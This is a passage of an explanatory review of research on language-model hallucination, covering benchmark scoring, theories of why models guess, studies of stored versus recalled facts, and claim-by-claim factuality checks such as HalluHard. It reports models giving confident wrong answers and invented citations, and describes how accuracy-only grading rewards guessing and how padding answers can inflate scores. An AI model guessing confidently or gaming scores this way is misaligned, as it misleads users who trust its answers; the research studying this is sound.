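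Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, and another Gemini 4 model, Argon, also has 4%. A year earlier, the same company's leading model had a rate of 88%. The net score also depends on accuracy. With accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*, both in per cent, it is *A* − *H* × (100 − *A*) / 100. Carbon isn't among the top three by net score, so its score is at most 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, it therefore answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

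If Carbon's accuracy were 60%, it would get 600 of 1,000 questions right and 16 wrong, and leave 384 without a full answer. Fable 5.2 would get 790 right and 120 wrong, and leave 90 without a full answer. Fable would give 190 more right answers but also 104 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A user who can look up whatever the model leaves open might reasonably prefer Carbon, since a confident error gives no sign that the answer needs checking.

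The hallucination rate is also a poor measure of progress by itself, because it can rise when a model learns more. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on 30, has a rate of 10 out of 40, or 25%. If its developers then teach it the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate doubles to 10 out of 20, or 50%, even though it gives no new false answers. The rate describes only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and these become fewer and perhaps harder as the model learns more.

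Very small models show the opposite problem. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest on the original version, at 1%. Models of this size can store few of the specialist facts in the test, so they can reach such rates only by declining nearly every question. The launch version's grading instructions also count an empty reply as not attempted, so even a model that broke down would appear cautious, and hallucination rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

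Net score limits this problem but doesn't remove it. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36 at launch, although every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The leaders now score above 60, so refusing everything would no longer place a model near the top, but it would still beat any model with a negative score.

### Errors in the test itself

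Benchmarks can mark a correct answer wrong when the question or its reference answer is faulty. To estimate how many of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, Wei and colleagues had another annotator answer 1,000 of them and examined the disagreements. They concluded that about 3% were. Some were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying by road or by air. Others had two valid answers, or reputable sources disagreed about the answer. For TruthfulQA, an outside checker disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of a sample, although Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these were the checker's own mistakes.

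Having a few per cent of reference answers wrong matters little when models get half the questions wrong, but it matters more as their scores approach the maximum. If 3% of the reference answers in AA-Omniscience were wrong, up to a quarter of Fable 5.2's supposed errors could be correct answers. Choosing hard questions makes the problem worse, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong reference answer appears to fail it, and the developers may keep the question because it looks hard. During Haas and colleagues' clean-up, which removed questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers and set acceptable ranges for numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% with no change to the model.

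Judge models also make mistakes, mostly on borderline replies. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with the judge on only two. But the judge had marked 56 of the extra annotator's answers wrong, and 15 of those turned out to be right. To find problem cases, Haas and colleagues had a judge grade each reply ten times and then examined the replies whose grades varied. Grades were least consistent for replies that included extra information, gave approximate numbers or partly refused to answer.

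Some of the inconsistency comes from the instructions. Under the launch version of AA-Omniscience's instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but in the worked example "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. SimpleQA's instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure, but accept 1.75 metres as the height of a man who is 1.73 metres tall. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with explicit ranges, so any number from 8,199 to 8,365 is now accepted when the reference answer is 8,282 United Nations volunteers.

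Contamination, a different kind of error, happens when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then repeat the answers, which inflates its score without making it more reliable on other questions. All of SimpleQA is public, which makes contamination hard to rule out. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compares scores on the public and private parts. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points, so there was no sign that models had learned the public questions. The comparison needs to be repeated as newer models train on text from after the release.

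Even with a perfect answer key, Fable 5.2's 12% would only be its error rate on difficult specialist questions, answered without looking anything up. It should make far fewer errors on easy questions, such as the capital of France, or when it can search. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. The questions are all in English, and many come from American or British sources. Since GPT-5 wrote them, the wording may also favour models from the same family.

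## Why models give false answers

Even the best model on AA-Omniscience often gives a wrong answer when it could admit that it doesn't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain that pretraining produces a model that makes up some facts even if every sentence in its training data is true. They add that post-training doesn't get rid of the problem because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing over "I don't know". The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and is a revised version of the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

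Models also give false answers when they fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that leading models had stored almost all the facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia, but often couldn't produce them when asked.

### Why true training data still lead to errors

Models repeat falsehoods from their training text, as TruthfulQA showed. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Their proof compares the task of writing statements with the task of judging them.

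In the judging task, half of the statements are valid and come from the same distribution as the training text. The other half are plausible falsehoods, picked at random. A language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are *E* possible false statements, the rule is to call a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and false otherwise. Let *M* be the share of statements that this rule misjudges, *V* the number of valid statements, and *G* the share of errors in the text that the model generates. Then, for any model:

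*G* ≥ 2*M* − *V*/*E* − δ

The term *V*/*E* is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration: the difference between how often the model generates statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/*E* and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

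The bound holds because each kind of misjudgement has a counterpart in the generated text:

- Suppose the model rates a false statement above 1/*E*. That statement makes up 1/(2*E*) of the judging task but more than 1/*E* of the model's output, so it counts at least twice as much in generation.
- Suppose the model rates some valid statements at 1/*E* or below, and these make up 30% of the training distribution. They are then 15% of the judging task. If δ is zero, the model also spends 30% of its output on low-rated statements. Valid ones can fill at most *V*/*E* of that space, because there are only *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The rest of the 30% must be false.

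For example, a model that must state a person's birthday but has no information about it might give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as false. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half of the judging task, so *M* is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

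Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict the training text better by scaling the probabilities of its high-rated statements up or down, and training would make that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

### Birthdays that appear only once

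The bound is more useful with an estimate of how many facts a model will lack. Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday examples in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays were not in the data. A pretrained model should get at least roughly that share wrong.

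The model may remember everyone who appears once, so its errors don't have to be about them. The number of people who appear once matters because it indicates how many others are missing.

The theorem applies to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, so there is no pattern to learn. There is only one way to write each answer, "I don't know" counts as valid, and the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Let *s* be the share of training examples that are the only one of their kind, *N* the number of examples, and *E* now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Then, with at least 99% probability:

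*G* ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With *s* = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18% for 100 million birthday examples but only about 8% for one million, because the term with √*N* then subtracts almost 12 percentage points. So 20% is a good approximation only for very large data sets.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows that if a birthday is random and the training data never mention it, a model can't do better than a coin toss at judging claims about that date. This is because the date could equally well be chosen after training. The supplement also describes a simple algorithm that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every date in the data. For everyone else, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random, which is right once in 365 times.

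Capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, so the bound does not cover them, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues add that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

Models have often invented references to books and articles, which are harder to explain this way. People usually mention a publication in several places, such as CVs, web pages and other papers, so few publications should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to represent a long list of titles.

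Errors in counting letters also don't come from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

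Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday it doesn't know, but right-or-wrong grading favours even a blind guess. This holds for any question, however unsure the model is, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses judge models to mark replies out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so WildBench may reward guessing too.

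The fixed penalty that Wei and colleagues suggested for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the test designer sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The table shows the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence. Where it is negative, the model should abstain.

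| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67%.)

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *t* is 0.75, answering raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

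Deducting marks for wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also penalised language models for errors, but mostly without stating the penalty in the questions. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state it in every question in mainstream benchmarks, because developers give less attention to specialised hallucination tests. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily will win when the penalty is low, and one that often declines to answer will win when it is high. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers.

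### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open-rubric" if it tells the model how the grader will score errors and abstentions. In February 2026, they tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers the question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and says "I don't know" otherwise.

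In the closed-rubric condition, the models received only the question. In the open-rubric condition, they also received the credit for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0, the instructions told the model always to make its best guess, so the researchers changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain.

The table gives the average score per question without the method and then with it.

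| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, although it reduced errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, the method raised every model's score at every penalty.

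Stating the penalty also helped without the consistency check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the scoring, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Kalai and colleagues found that the models generally abstained more as the threshold went up, with one exception, but still not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

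Open rubrics can also change which model scores higher. When given only the questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than the newer GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them. When the instructions told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, so its earlier lower score came from declining questions rather than from having less knowledge than o4-mini.

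The gains in the open, no-penalty column are weaker evidence than the others because they are only one or two points and come from a different method, which can't lose accuracy by abstaining. The experiment also doesn't show how the models would behave in ordinary use. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a confidence threshold, and a model that is cautious only when a question mentions a penalty would still guess for most users.

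The experiment also does not test whether accuracy scores cause models to hallucinate. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the preprint that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues propose an indirect effect, in which developers pick the data, training methods and models that raise the headline scores, and these tend to produce more guessing. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it contributes compared with, for example, human raters' preference for confident answers.

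### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They reject the use of results like the birthday theorem as proof that language models will always hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to everything else.

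In the birthday example, a model can avoid errors by abstaining without violating the bound. Suppose the training text always gives a date, but the model always replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, so *G* is zero. It misjudges the true date by giving it a probability of zero, so *M* is still 1/2. But "I don't know" makes up all of the model's output and none of the training text, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the inequality falls just below zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors.

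A model that avoids errors on unlearnable facts must be miscalibrated in the sense of δ, because it no longer imitates the training text, but its stated confidence can still be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training couldn't eliminate hallucination. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience shows that a model can decline to answer most questions it doesn't know the answer to.

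Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reply that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. They use Kalai and Vempala's (2024) earlier version of the theory, which has no prompts and counts a statement as true if the source of the training data could have produced it. They define a model's innovation as the probability that it produces a statement from outside its training data, and prove that a model with any innovation will, with high probability, hallucinate. More training data alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The earlier theory had left open, under its basic assumptions, whether a large enough training set could prevent hallucination.

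This result assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for facts that follow a rule. The sentence "3,417 + 2,905 = 6,322" may appear in no training text, but a model that has learned to add can still produce it reliably. Das and Srivastava rule out a model that makes new claims about arbitrary facts without ever being wrong, but a model can still abstain, since "I don't know" isn't a new statement if the phrase occurs in the training data.

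Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing regardless of a model's calibration or how the model works. Models that can search the web are unsure about fewer questions, but this grading still rewards them for guessing when a search finds nothing.

### Facts that models store but can't recall

The birthday theorem is about facts absent from the training data. Calderon and colleagues asked how many errors come from missing facts. Suppose a model can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. It may never have learned that the band was Oasis, or it may have learned this but be unable to produce it when asked that question. Both cases lower an accuracy score equally.

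To separate them, they built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten questions for each. An automated process based on Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts, wrote the questions, and used web search to discard questions with more than one good answer. The researchers then checked the results by hand and removed fewer than 2% of the facts. The ten questions test three things.

- **Storage (two questions).** The model sees the original Wikipedia passage, typically about 100 words, cut off just before the answer. It either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. A fact counts as encoded, meaning stored in the model's parameters, if the model is usually right on at least one of the two tasks.
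- **Recall (four questions).** The model gets no passage. Two direct questions ask for the item that comes later in the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two reverse questions ask for the item that comes first (who played their first gig there?). The model knows the fact only if it is usually right on all four.
- **Recognition (four questions).** These are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

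Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They collected eight responses to each question, with and without "thinking" (generating intermediate text before the answer), and graded more than 4 million responses in all. They left thinking out of the storage test because it might let a model work out a fact that it hadn't stored.

The best models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts tested. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without thinking, and still failed on 11–12% with thinking. More than 70% of the facts GPT-5.2 didn't know were ones it had encoded but failed to recall.

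Making a model larger mainly helps it store facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. But a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had encoded but failed to recall.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than popular ones, although the models had encoded most of both. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts, but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones.

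Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. Researchers call this asymmetry the reversal curse. But when the questions were multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. So the models had stored a link they could use in both directions, but they had trouble producing the answer without options to choose from.

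Thinking improved recall even though the questions don't require several steps of reasoning, and it helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and by 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Their answers to a given question also became more consistently correct, which suggests that the gains didn't come from producing more varied answers and getting one right by luck.

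The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests with the help of a long passage, but as known only if the model passes all four tests without help. The comparison between rare and popular facts is more convincing, because both groups have to meet the same standard. The share of encoded facts may be much lower for specialist questions like those in AA-Omniscience, because all the facts tested come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data.

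### How missing facts and failed recall fit together

The two accounts are compatible because they mostly describe different facts. A model can't have stored a birthday that appears in no training text, and the theorem about one-off facts estimates how often this happens. The theorem doesn't explain why GPT-5 fails to produce a fact that it can complete from the original passage.

The more general bound does cover such failures. If a model gives the right answer a very low probability when it sees the question, the judging rule will misclassify that answer, whatever the reason. But the rule uses only the probabilities with which the model generates text. A model that can pick Oasis from four options has information that these probabilities don't reflect, so the misclassification doesn't mean the model can't tell the true answer from the false ones. Failed recall may also partly explain why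 models invent references to publications that their training data mention several times, though WikiProfile doesn't test this.

A model can abstain whether it lacks a fact or fails to recall it, so the incentive to guess is relevant in both cases. WikiProfile can't show how strong that incentive is, because its prompts asked only for an answer and its scores exclude the few replies that made no attempt.

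How to fix an error depends on whether the fact was in the model's training data. More thinking has a good chance of recovering where Oasis first played, but it can't recover a birthday that was missing from the data. In that case, the model needs a document that gives the date, or it should answer "I don't know". Thinking also uses computing time, and limiting it to the questions where it helps would require the model to detect when its first answer is unreliable. In the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested, 10–20% of the facts were accessible only with thinking.

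## Checking long answers claim by claim

A grader can mark a one-line answer right or wrong, but a page-long biography may contain forty correct statements and two false ones. Researchers therefore split long answers into short statements called atomic claims, have a grader check each one separately, and report the share that are correct.

Three methods established this approach. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits generated biographies into atomic claims and counts how many of them Wikipedia supports. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. They also introduced F1@K, a score that also rewards an answer for containing more supported claims. VeriScore, by Song and colleagues (2024), is designed for answers that mix factual claims with material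 that can't be checked, such as opinions.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers still rely on SAFE. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines, along with the newer FaStFact and DnDScore. The newer methods mostly keep the same sequence of steps and aim to make one of them more efficient or more accurate.

### Splitting the answer

The three-sentence answer about Boris Johnson contains about five claims: his two periods as an MP, his term as Foreign Secretary, the month he became prime minister, and the fact that he still held the office on 1 September 2022. A language model usually splits the answer into these claims. It also has to make each claim understandable by itself, so it replaces "He" with "Boris Johnson" in "He was Foreign Secretary from July 2016 to July 2018".

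Language models are good at extracting claims from straightforward text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer it came from, and another 13 (3.2%) made sense only with the surrounding text.

Sentences with conditions are riskier to split into claims. "Michael Gove would have become prime minister if he had won the 2016 leadership contest" could turn into "Michael Gove became prime minister", a false claim that the answer never made. To prevent this, the method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) keeps negations, quantities, dates and words such as "might" in the claims.

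Smaller claims are easier to check, but they lose more of their context. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a conflict between isolating claims and restoring their context. A model that restores context may also add something that the answer didn't contain. *TriQua* (2026) compared splitting methods and found that VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand on their own but followed from the original text less often. Errors that the splitter introduces are counted against the model that wrote the answer.

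The score also depends on how finely the answer is split into claims. Suppose an answer wrongly states that Johnson was Foreign Secretary from July 2016 to July 2019. As a single claim, this is false and scores 0%. If the splitter separates the start date from the end date, one claim is true and the other false, so the sentence scores 50%. A model can raise its score by padding an answer with safe statements, such as "Boris Johnson is a politician."

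The next step is to decide which claims are verifiable. No search can settle whether Johnson was an entertaining speaker, and a grader that treats this as a factual claim will probably mark it unsupported. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. This is fairer to answers that include opinions or advice, but it leaves a vague answer with few claims that could be wrong.

### Finding evidence

For each claim, SAFE has a language model write up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. The model then decides whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues explain that this works well for facts in encyclopedias, but that the search service returns only snippets of web pages. If the evidence is in a table or a footnote, SAFE may reject a true claim. It may also accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

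The judge in *HalluHard* searches for up to five rounds, choosing up to two web pages and one PDF to read in each, and stops once it has enough evidence. A program then picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, for the final decision. FaStFact also uses longer passages from documents. It saves money by skipping the search for claims that a model can already judge confidently, although this could let through a false claim that the model confidently judges to be true.

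Some claims can't be checked on their own, even with a good search engine. For example, if an answer contains code that defines a function and then uses it, a search for the function's name will find nothing. Fan and colleagues therefore have their judge read the whole answer when it contains code.

### Turning labels into a score

After comparing a claim with the evidence, the judge labels it supported, refuted or undecided. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, 1 is refuted and 3 are undecided. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and there are two common ways to calculate it:

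- If undecided claims count as errors, precision is 16/20, or 80%.
- If they are left out, precision is 16/17, or 94%.

Some methods don't distinguish the two kinds of failure. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for example, uses only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", which is equivalent to the stricter calculation.

Precision alone favours short answers, since a model that states one safe fact gets 100%. F1@K therefore combines precision with a form of recall. The tester chooses a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should contain. With *S* supported claims and precision *P*, the formulas are:

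*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If *K* is 32, the example answer has a recall of 16/32, or 50%. The table shows how its score depends on *K* and on the treatment of undecided claims.

| *K* | Recall | F1@K, undecided claims count as errors | F1@K, undecided claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 89% | 97% |
| 32 | 50% | 62% | 65% |
| 64 | 25% | 38% | 40% |

The choice of *K* matters more here than the three undecided claims. Recall in this sense also doesn't measure whether an answer includes the facts the user needed, so a medical answer with 32 supported claims has full recall even if it omits an essential warning.

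F1@K can also reward a model for ignoring the user's instructions. With *K* at 32, the one-sentence answer "Boris Johnson was UK prime minister on 1 September 2022" scores 6%, because it contains a single claim. The three-sentence answer has five supported claims and scores 27%, although the user asked for one sentence. A fixed *K* suits only questions that need long answers.

The *Retromorphic Testing* method flags an entire answer if even one claim is unfaithful to the supplied documents, rather than averaging over the claims. This rule is sensible for a legal brief, but it fails long answers more often than short ones. If each claim independently had a 99% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims would pass 82% of the time and one with 100 claims only 37% of the time.

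### An encyclopedia written from memory

The treatment of undecided claims matters most when a model writes about obscure subjects. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote most of the rest. Each model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects that article linked to, and so on.

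Checking every claim would have cost too much, so Saeed and Razniewski checked only 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. They searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so an error in an article couldn't influence which evidence the search found. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's work, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and left the other 30.5% undecided.

The undecided share grew as the articles got further from Vannevar Bush, while the refuted share stayed at 2% or less.

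| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that claims fail the check mainly because the sources don't address them, rather than because the sources contradict them. They suggest that the model has correct information about obscure subjects that the available sources don't cover. This was clearly right in one case. Of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and left six undecided, but a wider set of websites supported five of those six.

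The refuted share is only a minimum for the share of false claims, so a low figure doesn't show that the model rarely makes things up. To refute a claim, a judge needs a source that contradicts it. If a model invents the school that a little-known engineer attended, there may be no such source, and the claim will be undecided. If all the labels are correct, between 1.2% and 31.7% of the claims in the random sample are false. If half of the undecided claims were false, the figure would be about 16%.

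Other evidence suggests that undecided claims are wrong more often than the rest. Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at recalling facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, and subjects without good sources are probably harder still. Some of the subjects in *LLMPEDIA* may not exist, since a model can invent a name, link to it and then write an article about it. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge this and say the evidence isn't enough to tell obscure knowledge from plausible hallucination.

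### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues reduce the number of undecidable claims by requiring the model to cite its sources. They built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy. On LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, the GPT-5 models hallucinated in only about 1% of claims even without a search engine, because LongFact asks about well-documented topics.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, half of them with only 5 to 30 citations, and the medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023. The sources were therefore probably in the models' training data. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in turn, so each conversation has three answers. Every question instructs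 the model to cite sources for its factual claims.

In the first three domains, the judge extracts cited claims and checks whether each source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but SimpleQA's developers required answers that don't change over time. For coding, the judge instead looks for packages, imports and functions that don't exist, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, and a single one makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

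The table gives hallucination rates without web search for some of the models in the paper, which dates from February 2026.

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal cases | Medical guidelines | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 36.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
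| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

Web search brought the lowest average down to 30.2%. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the figures are probably too high for the best models today.

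An average of 53.8% also doesn't mean that more than half of GPT-5.2's statements were false, because a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and the average combines rates for single claims with rates for whole coding answers. Citing papers from memory is also a hard test. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking gave a wrong reference for 28.1% of claims. For about another 47%, the reference was correct but the source didn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles are easier to remember because they appear all over the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text.

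Hallucinations became more common in later answers, except in coding. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, so part of the increase came from models repeating earlier mistakes. In coding, follow-up questions tended to be narrower than the first, which gave models fewer chances to make errors.

Thinking helped some models, but more thinking didn't always help further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without thinking, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Models that thought longer also cited more sources and made more claims, which gave them more chances to make errors.

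Fan and colleagues checked five randomly chosen claims from each answer to limit the advantage of short answers. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model that makes a few cautious claims can still get a better rate than one that gives a fuller answer.

They also tested models on 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and some real but obscure. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real. This may be because the training data contains traces of a real but obscure paper, enough to lead a model to guess.

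### How reliable the judges are

All these rates depend on a judge model. To test theirs, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the labels the students settled on, and how often the students agreed with each other.

| Comparison | Whether the source exists as cited | Whether it supports the claim |
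|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Judges are good at checking whether a source exists, but worse at deciding whether it supports a claim. HalluHard's judge did best at deciding support, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. But its lead over that model was three percentage points, or about four claims, so a larger test could easily reverse their order. The students labelled only research questions, and the judge may be more or less reliable on law or medicine.

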